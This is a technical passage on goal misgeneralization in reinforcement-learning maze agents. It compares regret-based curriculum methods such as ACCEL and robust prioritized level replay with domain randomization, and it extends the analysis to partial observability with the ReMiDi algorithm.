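*Keys and Chests* gives a reward of 1 for every chest the mouse opens, and each chest uses up one key. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and revealing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. The mouse can open at most three chests in either kind, and the episode ends when it has opened all three. A mouse that values keys for their own sake still does well in ordinary levels, where it needs all three keys, but in revealing levels it wastes time collecting keys it can't use.

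This proxy goal is harder to write down than the other two. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a reward that combines keys and chests in some proportion. Even a mouse whose only goal is to open chests will collect keys, and sometimes it should make a short detour for a second key before opening the first chest.

Opening chests late reduces the mouse's return only slightly, because the discount factor is 0.999. A chest opened on the last step is still worth 0.88, so a mouse that opens three chests earns at least 2.64 out of 3, however many keys it gathers first. If three chests are within reach and the return is far below 2.64, the mouse left chests unopened when its 128 steps ran out.

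### Generating and labelling the levels

Each task has two random generators, one for ordinary levels and one for revealing levels. A share α of the training levels comes from the revealing generator. Both generators put a wall on each available square with 25% probability, and neither checks whether the mouse can reach its goal. In the corner task, the revealing generator then puts the cheese on any open square. In the dish task, it places the cheese and the dish independently.

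The labels are therefore approximate. In the corner task, about 7% of levels from the revealing generator have walls that cut off the cheese, and about one in 169 has the cheese in the corner by chance. Neither kind of level penalises corner-seeking, so a nominal 10% share of revealing levels is really about 9.2%.

In Keys and Chests, a level can also be wrongly classed as "ordinary". Walls may seal off most of its chests, so that a mouse wastes time if it collects every key. Training at α = 0 can therefore include a few levels that penalise the proxy.

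The researchers used simple rules to quickly count the revealing levels an adversary selected. A level counted as revealing if the cheese was outside the corner, if the cheese and dish were on different squares, or if there were 10 keys and 3 chests. These rules ignore walls, but the resulting error is probably small for the two cheese tasks because the regret-based adversaries soon stopped selecting mazes with unreachable cheese.

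For the exact regret estimator, the shortest path to the cheese is enough in the corner task. In the dish task, the path must also avoid the dish unless the cheese is on it. Keys and Chests needs a larger calculation. In a revealing level, there are:

- 720 ways to pick three of the ten keys in order
- 6 orders for the three chests
- 5 ways to interleave keys and chests so that the mouse always has a key when it reaches a chest

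That makes 21,600 sequences. The program adds up the shortest-path distances along each one, works out the discounted return, and keeps the highest.

*jaxgmg*, a code library by one of the paper's authors, contains most of the components needed for a similar test, including the three tasks, several maze generators and a maze solver. Its documentation describes it as unfinished research code, and its training program covers only some of the tasks.

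In the library's speed measurements, the slow parts of a test are solving mazes and producing colour images. On a laptop, *jaxgmg* simulates about 3.2 million steps per second in the corner task, so simulating 200 million steps takes about a minute. It generates nearly a million 13-by-13 mazes per second but solves only about 1,350. Robust prioritized level replay samples about 3.1 million mazes in a run, and solving them all on the laptop would take about 38 minutes. Colour images cut the simulation speed to about 50,000 steps per second, which is a good reason to run a first test on simple grids.

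### Five methods and eleven shares

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared five training methods: domain randomization, robust prioritized level replay with the max-latest and oracle-latest regret estimators, and ACCEL with the same two estimators. Max-latest uses the best return the agent has recorded in a level, while oracle-latest uses the true maximum return. Testing both adversaries, prioritized level replay and ACCEL, with both estimators makes it possible to distinguish problems in the search for levels from problems in estimating regret.

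They trained each method at eleven values of α. Nine range from 0.00001 to 0.1, each roughly three times the last, and the other two, 0 and 1, are baselines. The α = 0 baseline indicates how badly a mouse does in revealing levels if it never trained on any, though its return need not be zero because a corner-seeking mouse sometimes runs into the cheese. Training at α = 1 indicates how well this network can do in revealing levels, some of which are impossible.

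Everything else stayed the same within a task. All methods used the same convolutional network architecture, without memory, and updated the network with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. Every run used 200 million steps for these updates in the cheese tasks and 400 million in Keys and Chests.

| Task | Random seeds | Domain randomization | Regret-based methods |
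|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | 8 | 40 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Cheese on a Dish | 3 | 40 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Keys and Chests | 5 | 60 minutes | 110 minutes |

The times are for one run on a single Nvidia A100 graphics processor, and include the steps that the adversaries used only to score levels. Five methods, eleven shares and these numbers of seeds make 880 runs, which took about 1,200 hours of processor time. A smaller test of three methods at four shares, with five seeds each, would take 60 runs, or at most 80 hours in the corner task.

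After training, the researchers tested each agent in 256 new levels from the revealing generator, so β, the share of revealing levels in deployment, was close to 1. They ran the agent for 512 steps per level, which allows at least four attempts. If most levels end in clear success or failure, the standard error for a single agent is at most about 0.03. Differences between seeds can be much larger than this near a threshold, where some runs may learn the intended goal and others the proxy. The dish task used three seeds, which is enough for only a rough estimate of how often that happens.

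### Three measurements for a diagnosis

A low return in revealing levels proves only that something went wrong. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues also made an agent fail by changing the image contrast, which kept its skills from carrying over. Return alone doesn't distinguish that agent from the one that played well but went past the coin.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore measured three things for every combination of method and α:

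1. the return in revealing levels under the intended goal
2. the return in ordinary levels under the intended goal
3. the return in revealing levels under the proxy goal

They never trained on the proxy reward and used it only to score the finished agents. In the corner task, the three measurements separate four kinds of mouse:

| Mouse | Ordinary levels | Revealing levels | Proxy return in revealing levels |
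|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the cheese | High | High | Low |
| Seeks the corner | High | Low | High |
| Gets lost when the cheese moves | High | Low | Low |
| Never learned to find its way | Low | Low | Low |

Without the proxy return, the second and third mice look identical, but they need different remedies. The second needs an incentive to stop heading for the corner, while the third may only need more practice with unusual mazes.

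Whether a return is high or low depends on the maximum achievable, and the generator's settings imply three different maximums in the corner task. Walls cut off the cheese in about 18% of ordinary levels, so a perfect cheese-seeker averages no more than 0.82 there. In revealing levels, its maximum average return is about 0.93. The corner itself is a wall in a quarter of revealing levels and is cut off in roughly 18% of the rest, so a perfect corner-seeker has a proxy return of about 0.6. Someone who expected 1 might wrongly conclude that it pursued the corner only part of the time.

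Keys and Chests has no such simple score for the proxy, so the researchers recorded the average number of keys the mouse was carrying. The mouse can use at most three keys in a revealing level, so carrying more than three suggests it is collecting keys for their own sake. An average below three is harder to interpret, because even a hoarding mouse starts each episode with no keys, which lowers its average.

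In the cheese tasks, every method earned a high return in ordinary levels at every value of α. The proxy measurements rose where the intended return in revealing levels fell. The failing agents could still navigate and used that skill to reach the corner or the dish, which is goal misgeneralization as Langosco and colleagues define it.

One exception occurred in Keys and Chests, where agents trained only on revealing levels (α = 1) did worse in ordinary levels because they had never seen a maze with few keys and many chests. A designer who measured performance only on revealing levels would miss this failure.

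Average returns can also hide mixed behaviour. Dorn, Alex and Krueger, in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and that their choice between goals was often inexplicable. A mouse with an intended return of 0.5 and a proxy return of 0.5 may visit the corner and then the cheese in half the mazes and get stuck in the others. Or it may go only to the cheese in half and only to the corner in the rest. Counting the episodes in which the mouse reached only the cheese, only the corner, both or neither would distinguish these cases without extra training.

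The proxy measurement requires a designer to name the proxy first. The measurement takes much less work than Langosco and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices, but it can miss a proxy that nobody thought to score. If an agent has a high return in ordinary levels but low scores on both goals in revealing ones, it may be navigating badly in the revealing levels or competently pursuing another goal.

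### Where each method starts to fail

Domain randomization failed in all three tasks when revealing levels were rare enough, as Theorem 1 allows. The thresholds differed by a factor of about ten:

| Task | Domain randomization | Regret-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Misgeneralizes below about 10% | All four hold at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | Holds down to about 1% | Hold at lower shares than domain randomization |
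| Keys and Chests | Misgeneralizes below about 10% | Most hold at lower shares, but ACCEL with max-latest does worse than domain randomization |

Each threshold is approximate because neighbouring values of α differ by a factor of about three, so "about 10%" could mean anything between 3% and 10%.

These failures occurred even though training included revealing levels. If each parallel environment plays one level per cycle, domain randomization trains the agent on about 1.6 million levels in a run of the corner task. At α = 0.01, about 16,000 of those come from the revealing generator. The agent still learned to favour the corner, because the remaining levels rewarded going there.

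ACCEL with oracle-latest was the most robust method. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that it largely avoided goal misgeneralization in every task at every positive share of revealing mazes they tested, down to 0.00001. At that share, ACCEL's random generator would supply only about 16 revealing mazes in a run of the corner task, so the agent had to learn from replays and edited copies of them. This is strong evidence that how many times an agent trains on revealing levels matters more than how many different ones the generator supplies.

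Robust prioritized level replay with max-latest was generally the least robust of the regret-based methods, though it still did better than domain randomization in the corner task. It can't edit levels, and it can't detect high regret in a level where the agent has never done well.

The exact minimax-regret policy would do well at any α, so the regret-based methods did not find it at values of α below their thresholds. They still give a designer a wider margin of safety than domain randomization. At a revealing share of 1%, replacing domain randomization with any of the four methods fixed the corner task. At 0.001%, the result depended on the quality of both the adversary and its regret estimates.

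### Did the adversary repeat the revealing levels?

A better final return could have causes other than the one in the theory; for example, the adversary might simply supply harder mazes in general. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore also recorded how often the adversary selected revealing levels, averaged over all of training.

In the two cheese tasks, both adversaries selected revealing levels more often than the random generator produced them, with either estimator. In Keys and Chests, they did so with oracle-latest but not with max-latest. As α fell, revealing levels made up a smaller share of those the adversaries selected, and eventually the share was too small to prevent goal misgeneralization. This pattern supports the proposed explanation, because the adversaries helped only where they raised the share of revealing levels enough.

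The average share of revealing levels selected can mislead, because the share should change during training. Revealing levels stand out for their high regret only once the mouse has mastered ordinary mazes. If it then learns to seek the cheese, their regret falls and the adversary gains less by repeating them. A successful run can therefore have a modest average, and a high average may mean that the mouse never learned from those levels. Plotting the share over time, next to the return in revealing levels, would distinguish these cases.

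The recorded share also classifies levels by the cheese's position rather than by their regret. A maze with the cheese one square from the corner counts the same as one with the cheese on the far side of the grid, although a corner-seeking mouse is much more likely to reach the cheese by accident in the first maze. Two adversaries with equal shares could therefore train the mouse very differently.

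### Blind spots in the cheese maps

The average return over 256 random mazes doesn't show where an agent fails. To find out, the researchers fixed the wall layout and starting square and made 122 mazes that differed only in the position of the cheese. They ran an agent in all 122 and coloured each square by its average return when the cheese was there. They repeated this for every method and every α in the corner task, using the agent from the first of the eight seeds.

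Agents trained with better adversaries and estimators, or with larger shares of revealing levels, reached the cheese from more of the 122 positions. But some maps still had blind spots, positions where the agent did badly despite doing well elsewhere.

If a mouse fails completely at 6 of the 122 cheese positions, its average return falls by only about 5%, which is easy to mistake for noise. But its maximum regret is at least 0.88 if the cheese was within reach. Such a mouse is far from a minimax-regret policy, and it would get zero return in a deployment that always put the cheese on one of those six squares.

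Some of the gaps may be places where the agent never saw cheese in training, since neither replay nor ACCEL's edits moved it there. Gaps could also come from ordinary navigation errors, and the map for the agent trained at α = 1 helps separate these causes. If that agent also fails at a square, the route there is probably hard to learn. If it succeeds, the other agent's failure is more likely to come from its training mixture.

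These maps come from one maze and one seed per setting, so they show that blind spots exist but not how common they are. Extending the technique is practical, because testing ten wall layouts with all eight seeds would need 80 times as many test episodes but no further training. The technique also applies to any feature that a designer suspects is a proxy, as long as the simulator can change that feature without changing the rest of the level.

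### Why ACCEL failed in Keys and Chests

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it used max-latest, which estimates regret from the agent's own record. It was also the worst of the adversaries with this kind of estimate, though it was the best with exact regret estimates.

Max-latest depends on lucky successes, which are rarer here than in the corner task. In a revealing level, the mouse would have to open all three chests in the maze within 128 steps, and some may be out of reach. An ordinary level has ten chests, so a mouse wandering with keys is much more likely to come across one.

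Suppose a key-collecting mouse opens one chest in a revealing level before time runs out and has never opened more. Its recorded best and current average are both about 1, so max-latest scores the level 0, even though the true regret is close to 2 if all three chests are within reach. In an ordinary level, the same mouse may once have opened three chests and now average two. That level scores about 1, so the adversary keeps it and drops the revealing level, which has about twice the regret.

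Robust prioritized level replay had the same faulty scores, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that these scores harmed ACCEL more because ACCEL is more flexible. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits never changed the number of keys or chests, so an ordinary level with too high a score produced more ordinary levels, which could displace revealing ones from the buffer. Domain randomization, by contrast, kept the revealing levels at their original share.

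The results with oracle-latest make this explanation convincing. With exact regret, the same adversary, edits and network avoided goal misgeneralization at every positive share tested, so the search was evidently good enough and the problem was the regret estimate.

The researchers propose two ways to get better estimates: training a separate policy to find the maximum return, or using a value network's predictions. Neither is certain to work, because PAIRED's second agent and some value-based scores have done badly in other tasks.

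Labelling the revealing levels makes this failure visible during training. If a mouse still collects useless keys and the adversary replays revealing levels no more often than the generator produces them, the compute would be better used for domain randomization with more revealing levels until the regret estimate improves.

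## How level edits, training time and observations change the result

In the main maze experiments, ACCEL's edits never moved the cheese, each run in the cheese tasks lasted 200 million steps, revealing levels could have cheese anywhere in the maze, and the dish occupied six input channels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied each of these choices in a separate follow-up experiment.

### Edits that copy revealing levels and edits that create them

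ACCEL fills its buffer partly with edited copies of levels that the agent has just replayed. To see how much its success depends on what the edits can change, the researchers combined three kinds of small edit:

- A *preserving edit* changes walls or starting positions but leaves a revealing level revealing and an ordinary level ordinary.
- A *biased edit* makes the level revealing with probability α and ordinary otherwise, whatever it was before.
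- An *unrestricted edit* ignores α. It moves the cheese to a random square in the corner task, and moves the cheese and the dish independently in the dish task. In Keys and Chests, it tosses a coin to choose between 10 keys with 3 chests and 3 keys with 10 chests.

They then compared four versions of ACCEL, each of which made 12 edits to every copied level:

- **Identity**, the version in the main experiments, makes 12 preserving edits.
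- **Constant** makes 11 preserving edits and then one biased edit.
- **Binomial** chooses each edit separately, with a 1 in 12 chance that it is biased and otherwise a preserving edit.
- **Unrestricted** makes 11 preserving edits and then one unrestricted edit.

Suppose that α is 0.001 and that 100 of the 256 levels in a replay batch are revealing. Leaving aside walls that seal off the cheese, the expected number of revealing levels among the 256 edited copies is:

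| Version | Revealing copies |
|---|---|
| Identity | 100 |
| Constant | 0.3 |
| Binomial | 35 |
| Unrestricted, cheese tasks | about 254 |
| Unrestricted, Keys and Chests | 128 |

Identity edits produce more revealing levels from those the adversary has already found, whereas the last step of a constant edit turns almost every copy of a revealing level into an ordinary one. The original stays in the buffer, but its edited copies are no more likely to be revealing than new levels from the generator. Constant ACCEL therefore has about as many chances to find a revealing level as robust prioritized level replay, which runs an extra generation cycle in place of ACCEL's edit cycle.

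Binomial edits are in between. The chance that all 12 edits are preserving is (11/12)¹², or about 35%, and in that case a copy of a revealing level is still revealing.

The results followed the same order. Constant ACCEL did worse than identity ACCEL, and binomial ACCEL generally came between them. Identity ACCEL did better than binomial ACCEL even though binomial edits, unlike identity edits, can turn an ordinary level into a revealing one. So when revealing levels are rare, copying the ones already found seems to matter more than having another slow source of new ones.

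Unrestricted ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization even at α = 0, where the generator never produces a revealing level. It filled its buffer with revealing levels whether it used exact regret or max-latest.

This success depends on what the designer put into the edits. In the cheese tasks, the designer must know that the cheese can move and have a simulator that can move it, but doesn't need to suspect that the corner is a proxy. In Keys and Chests, the edit contains the exact numbers of keys and chests used in the test levels. A designer who knew those numbers could generate such levels from the start. Abdel Sadek and colleagues treated the unrestricted version as a baseline and expected it to perform about as well as training at α = 1.

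A more realistic editor would make random changes across many features, without any information about which one matters. Suppose a level has 50 adjustable features, one of them the cheese's position, and each copy gets a random change to one feature. ACCEL makes about 1.6 million copies in a run of the corner task, so about 31,000 of them (2%) would have the cheese in a new place, even at α = 0. ACCEL could then select these copies by their estimated regret. New cheese positions would also reduce the blind spots that remain when every copy keeps its parent's cheese position.

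ATLAS, the system that varies mazes and instructions together, provides some support for broad editing. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues found that ACCEL did significantly worse when they disabled either maze edits or instruction edits. They measured task success, not goal misgeneralization, but an adversary can't explore a feature that neither its generator nor its edits can change.

### Can longer training replace an adversary?

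Longer training also gives the agent more experience of revealing levels. The researchers tested this in Cheese on a Dish, where domain randomization had been most robust. They extended training to 500 million steps for every method except domain randomization, which they extended to 1,500 million, and measured return in revealing levels every 100 million steps. They ran each setting with three random seeds.

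At α = 0.001, domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. Theorem 1 would suggest this if longer training reduces ε, the distance from the best possible average return. At lower values of α, extra training helped less and less. Even after 1,500 million steps, domain randomization did not reach the level that most regret-based methods reached within 200 million.

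These step counts leave out the adversaries' scoring steps, so processor time is a fairer comparison. If time grows in proportion to steps, a domain randomization run of 1,500 million steps takes about 5 hours, while a regret-based run of 200 million steps takes 80 minutes.

The failure at lower shares does not rule out success with longer training. If each parallel environment plays one level per cycle, domain randomization at α = 0.0001 meets about 1,200 revealing levels in 1,500 million steps. That is fewer than the roughly 1,600 it meets in the first 200 million steps at α = 0.001, and it was still misgeneralizing at that point.

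Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, offer a reason why the required training time might grow even faster than revealing levels become rare. They study an idealised learner that weighs regret against complexity. After n episodes, it prefers the policy with the lower value of

n · G + λ · log n

Here G is the policy's average regret over the training levels. The *local learning coefficient* λ measures the policy's complexity by how precisely the network's weights must be set to keep regret near its local minimum. A simple policy has a low λ because many nearby settings of the weights perform almost as well.

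If a corner-seeking policy is simpler than a cheese-seeking one but has more regret, the learner prefers it at first. The preference switches at the number of episodes n\* that satisfies

n\* / log n\* = (difference in λ) / (difference in G)

Suppose the corner-seeker loses L on average in revealing levels and nothing elsewhere, so the difference in G is αL. If α falls to a tenth and the difference in λ stays the same, n\*/log n\* must rise tenfold, so n\* rises slightly more than tenfold. A switch that took 1 million episodes would take about 12 million.

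Elliott and colleagues tested the general picture in a corner task without inner walls. They used the same network design as the 2025 experiments and trained for average return. In a typical run, with the cheese placed at random in 60% of levels, the agent went through three stages:

1. It moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
2. It headed for the top-left region and picked up the cheese if it could do so on the way.
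3. It went straight to the cheese.

The agent stayed in each of the first two stages for a long time and then changed quickly. Across 25 runs with these settings, the average estimate of λ rose from 28 to 126 to 329. Stopping training during either of those stages would have produced an agent that favoured the corner, even though most of its training levels had the cheese elsewhere.

The formula is proved for the idealised learner, but its exact relationship to gradient descent is still an open question. The team's statistics on the timing of these switches cover only shares between 0.4 and 0.7, so the twelvefold increase for rare levels is still a hypothesis. The experiment shows that a flat return curve can come before a sudden improvement, so a flat curve is weak evidence that the agent has finished learning.

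### Revealing levels that are too much alike

In the main corner task, a revealing level could have its cheese almost anywhere. A designer may only have milder exceptions, where the cheese is always near its usual corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues simulated this with a generator that placed the cheese only within a c-by-c region around the top-left corner. At c = 1 every level is ordinary, and at c = 13 the cheese can be anywhere in the maze. They varied c, trained each method for 200 million steps, and tested the agents with cheese placed across the whole maze.

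Domain randomization got a low return for every region size. The regret-based methods raised the share of narrow revealing levels, but this prevented goal misgeneralization only in some cases.

An adversary can easily get a positive score from a level with cheese close to the corner. A mouse can enter the corner only from the square below it or the square to its right. If the cheese is on one of these squares and the mouse uses both routes equally often, it will get the cheese by accident in half its attempts. Max-latest therefore soon records a success and scores the level at about 0.5, whereas a level with distant cheese may stay at 0.

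However, narrow levels rule out fewer wrong goals. Suppose c is 3, so the cheese is always in one of 9 squares out of 169. These levels penalise a mouse that stops in the corner, but not one that goes to the top-left region and searches there. The second mouse may have almost no regret in any level the generator can produce, so neither replay nor identity edits can expose its mistake.

The adversary therefore could not reach most of the test levels, so Theorem 2's guarantee does not cover them. Where agents succeeded across the whole maze, their networks had generalized from nearby cheese to distant cheese, which is useful but not something a designer can count on.

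Training may not have covered the problem even if a high share of the levels in the buffer are revealing. The designer should also check how varied those levels are and test the agent on cheese positions outside their range. If the agent fails there, repeating the same levels is unlikely to help much, and letting the generator or the edits move the cheese further would be better.

### How the dish's input channels bias the agent

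The fourth experiment varied D, the number of input channels that mark the dish's position. D was six in the main experiments. The cheese kept its single channel, and the intended and proxy goals stayed the same.

With D = 1, all methods were somewhat robust, even at small values of α. Adding channels made domain randomization significantly more likely to misgeneralize, while the regret-based methods performed about as well as before.

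A simplified calculation shows why duplicate channels might have this effect. It uses one filter in the network's first layer, with a separate weight for each channel and all weights starting at zero. In an ordinary level, the cheese and the dish are on the same square, so the one cheese weight and six dish weights receive the same updates and reach the same value w. When the objects are later on different squares, the filter's response is w to the cheese and 6w to the dish. Real networks start from random weights and have many layers, so the ratio won't be exactly six, but the bias is in the same direction.

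Prominence also matters in image-based tasks. Brown and Young found that, of the colours and shapes in their mazes, the cross shape most influenced which objects agents pursued, and the colour black had the least influence. They had not duplicated any channels to favour crosses.

The adversaries raised the share of revealing levels by about the same amount as D changed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that extra channels don't stop the adversary from detecting high-regret levels, though they may affect how the agent responds to training on them. This is plausible because max-latest and oracle-latest use returns, not observations. A mouse that goes to the dish misses the cheese and has high regret, no matter how many channels encode the dish.

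The 1% threshold for domain randomization in the dish task therefore applies only to the six-channel version. A designer who adds a sensor or changes the input format should remeasure the threshold, even if the levels and rewards stay the same. Removing duplicate inputs for a suspected proxy is an easy precaution. The regret-based methods' insensitivity to D is more useful for proxies that nobody has identified.

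### Edits, estimator or compute

Broader edits are the best option when the simulator can change features that the current generator keeps fixed. They were the only change that worked at α = 0, and they need little extra computation. Mead and colleagues point out that ACCEL still relies on random mutations, so the designer's choice of mutations limits which new levels it can produce.

If the adversary already has revealing levels but discards them, improving the regret estimate should come before changing the edits. In Keys and Chests with max-latest, binomial ACCEL did as badly as identity ACCEL, so a different mix of edits did not compensate for biased scores. Exact regret estimates solved the problem without any change to the original edits.

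Improving the estimate with more attempts can take a lot of experience. The extra steps used to extend domain randomization from 200 million to 1,500 million would cover about 10 million failed attempts of 128 steps each. That is only about three more tries for each of the 3.1 million new mazes that robust prioritized level replay samples in a run. If the mouse has a 1% chance of reaching the cheese on each try, three more tries raise the chance of recording a success from 1% to about 4%. Where a solver is possible, it is much more efficient, since a laptop can solve all those mazes in 38 minutes.

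Training longer with domain randomization makes most sense when revealing levels are only slightly too rare and no reliable regret estimate is available. In the dish task, longer training was enough when 0.1% of levels were revealing, but not at the lower percentages tested.

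## Regret stagnation when the agent cannot tell levels apart

In the 2025 experiments, the mouse can see the whole maze, so a single policy can be optimal in every level. Robots and many other agents see much less of their surroundings. If two levels look the same but require different actions, every policy has regret in at least one of them. An adversary that searches for high regret may keep choosing those two levels, and the agent then stops improving in the others. Beukman and colleagues call this problem *regret stagnation*.

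### Two mazes that look the same

Their example is a pair of T-shaped mazes. The agent turns left or right, then receives a reward of 1 if it reaches the goal and −1 if it doesn't. The goal is on the left in one maze and on the right in the other, but the agent can't see it.

If the agent turns left with probability q, its regret is 2(1 − q) in the maze with the goal on the left and 2q in the other. These always add up to 2, so the larger is at least 1. Turning left with probability 1/2 gives a regret of 1 in both mazes, which is the lowest achievable maximum. This is *irreducible regret*, which no single policy can remove because levels with different best actions look the same to the agent.

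The level space also contains ordinary mazes, which look different from the T-mazes. Reaching the goal in an ordinary maze earns 0.9 and failing earns 0, so regret is at most 0.9. A perfect adversary therefore ends up choosing each T-maze half the time and never choosing an ordinary maze, even if the agent can't solve any of the ordinary ones. The agent then gets no practice in ordinary mazes, even though it has nothing more to learn in the T-mazes.

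Hidden information does not always cause irreducible regret. Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, give an exact formula for a choice between two actions. Let δ be the cost of the first action minus the cost of the second, which depends on the hidden state. Given everything the agent has observed, the irreducible regret is

½ · ( E|δ| − |E δ| )

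where E is the average over the hidden states that fit the observations. If the first action is turning left and cost is the negative of return, δ is −2 when the goal is on the left and 2 when it is on the right. At even odds, the formula gives ½ · (2 − 0) = 1. If the goal is on the left 90% of the time, it gives ½ · (2 − 1.6) = 0.2.

The formula gives zero exactly when one action is best in every hidden state that fits the observations. For example, if a mouse doesn't know which of two rooms contains the cheese, but the same corridor leads to both, its uncertainty causes no regret at the first step.

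### When a corner-seeking policy satisfies minimax regret

Suppose the corner task also includes the two T-mazes, and that the cheese in every other maze is worth 0.9. Two mice each toss a coin in the T-mazes. In the other mazes, one heads for the corner and the other fetches the cheese. Each mouse's largest regret is 1, and both follow minimax-regret policies, so the objective does not favor the mouse that learned the intended goal.

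Every policy has a regret of at least 1 in one of the T-mazes, so a perfect adversary never chooses a revealing maze with a regret of 0.9. Training with this adversary could therefore be worse than domain randomization, which includes revealing levels at their original share α.

The amount of irreducible regret affects how far training corrects the mouse's behavior. If a wrong turn earned 0 instead of −1, turning at random would leave a regret of only 0.5 in each T-maze. A perfect adversary would then choose revealing mazes until the mouse fetched the cheese in about 44% of its attempts, when its regret there would fall to 0.5. Training could stop at that point, even though the mouse would still head for the corner more often than not.

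### Theorem 3 and the irreducible regret gap

Theorem 2 limits the loss in deployment to ε, but it assumes that the agent can observe which level it is in. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend it to agents that can't. The policies available to such an agent form a set Φ, and each policy must act the same way whenever its observations are the same. Regret in a level now means the shortfall from the best policy in Φ for that level. In a T-maze, the best return is still 1, because "always turn left" and "always turn right" both belong to Φ.

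The irreducible regret of a level distribution is the lowest average regret that any policy in Φ can achieve on it. The *irreducible regret gap* compares this with the lowest achievable maximum regret:

g(Λ_deploy) = min over π in Φ of [max over Λ of G(π; Λ)] − min over π in Φ of G(π; Λ_deploy)

Theorem 3 states that every policy π in Φ whose largest regret is within ε of the lowest achievable satisfies

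V(π; Λ_deploy) ≥ max V(π′; Λ_deploy) − ε − g(Λ_deploy)

where the maximum runs over the policies in Φ.

The bound holds because the policy's average regret in deployment can't exceed its largest regret, which is at most the lowest achievable maximum plus ε. This average is the sum of the irreducible regret of Λ_deploy, which even the best available policy has, and the policy's own shortfall from the best available return. Subtracting the irreducible regret leaves a shortfall of at most ε + g.

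With the two T-mazes in the level space, the lowest achievable maximum regret is 1. The table gives the gap for four deployments, with ε set to 0:

| Levels in deployment | Irreducible regret | Gap g | Best available return | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing mazes only | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Half revealing mazes, half T-mazes (evenly split) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| T-mazes only, evenly split | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
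| T-mazes only, goal on the left in 90% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

In the first row, the guarantee is useless because a mouse that never touches the cheese earns 0. The mazes in that row are fully visible and the mouse could be optimal in all of them, but two T-mazes that never occur in deployment make the guarantee fail. In the last row, a mouse that tosses a coin earns exactly the guaranteed return because it ignores the odds, which suggests that the adversary's choices can also distort an agent's beliefs.

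### Refining the objective

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest closing the gap with a refinement like the one Beukman and colleagues propose, which keeps minimax regret but adds a way to choose among the policies that satisfy it. The refinement depends on *trajectories*, the sequences of observations and actions in an episode so far.

The first stage is ordinary minimax-regret training, which produces a policy and a set of levels that the adversary chose. The next stage is a *refined game* with two restrictions:

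- The adversary can choose only levels that it has not chosen before.
- The agent must keep its old behaviour on every trajectory that could occur when the old policy plays the old levels. It can change its behaviour on all other trajectories.

Each further stage adds the newly chosen levels to the set. Once the adversary has chosen every level, the result is a *Bayesian level-perfect minimax-regret* policy.

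In the first stage of the corner task, the adversary settles on the T-mazes and the mouse on a coin toss. In the second stage, the adversary can't choose the T-mazes, so the revealing mazes have the highest regret of those left. The mouse can see that it is not in a T-maze, so it can change its behaviour in the revealing mazes, and the policy with the lowest maximum regret always fetches the cheese.

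Beukman and colleagues prove that each stage leaves regret unchanged in the levels chosen earlier and never increases the largest regret in the levels not yet chosen. The policy therefore remains a minimax-regret policy. Keeping the old policy is always allowed, so the best response can't be worse than it.

They also prove that the final policy acts as if it held a belief about which level it is in, updated that belief by Bayes' rule, and chose the optimal action given that belief. The initial belief comes from the adversary's level distributions, which may not match the distribution of levels in deployment.

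The refined policy may not have the lowest possible worst-case regret on the later levels, because it must keep its earlier behaviour wherever the trajectories overlap. If a third maze looks exactly like the T-mazes, and turning left earns 0.9 while turning right earns 0, the agent must still choose left or right with equal probability, so its regret is 0.45.

Applying minimax regret afresh after every observation would be simpler, but it can ruin a good policy. In a counterexample from the same paper, an agent must bet $100 on whether it is in level A or level B after seeing a signal that is right 99% of the time. Following the signal earns $98 on average, a regret of $2 compared with always winning. But both levels are still possible after the signal, and minimax regret does not weight them by probability. The agent therefore bets by coin toss, which earns nothing on average and has a regret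 of $100.

### ReMiDi step by step

ReMiDi, short for Refining Minimax Regret Distributions, is an algorithm for finding such a policy. In theory, it trains each stage to equilibrium and continues until the adversary has chosen every level. The practical version uses a few level buffers and a single policy network:

1. Run robust prioritized level replay with one buffer for a fixed number of iterations, 1,000 in the maze experiments.
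2. Keep that buffer and start an empty one.
3. As the agent plays each new level, take the same actions in every level of the earlier buffers and compare the observations.
4. Reject the new level if its whole trajectory matches one from an earlier buffer. Otherwise, store it if its regret is high enough.
5. Update the policy only on the parts of trajectories that differ from those in the earlier buffers.
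6. Start another buffer after the same number of iterations, and stay with the last one for the rest of training.

Comparing wall layouts instead of observations would not work because the T-mazes in the experiments have randomly generated boundaries. Each stored layout is unique, even though they all play identically.

The maze experiments used four buffers of 256 levels each. Once three are full, checking a new level means simulating the agent's actions in 768 stored ones. ReMiDi also doesn't fully enforce the rule about keeping old behaviour, because all behaviour depends on the same network weights, and an update on a new trajectory can change what the agent does on an old one. Beukman and colleagues suggest retraining on the earlier buffers from time to time, but did not do this in their experiments.

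### Experiments with irreducible regret

Beukman and colleagues compared ReMiDi with standard regret-based training in five settings. They used exact regret wherever they could calculate it, so that estimation errors would not affect the comparison.

The simplest setting is a table of six one-step levels, each with two actions. The correct action earns 0.1, 0.7 or 1, depending on the level, and the wrong action loses the same amount. When every level had its own observation, standard training reached zero regret in all six.

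The researchers then paired the levels so that the agent could not tell the two in each pair apart. In one pair, both levels have stakes of 1 and opposite correct actions, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is 1. Each of the other two pairs combines stakes of 0.1 and 0.7. The best policy there chooses the action that suits the larger stake 87.5% of the time, which limits regret to 0.175. Choosing at random gives a regret of up to 0.7, which is still below 1, so a minimax-regret adversary would not select these pairs to correct it. Standard training quickly concentrated on the pair with stakes of 1 and left avoidable regret in the others. ReMiDi reached the lowest achievable regret in all three pairs.

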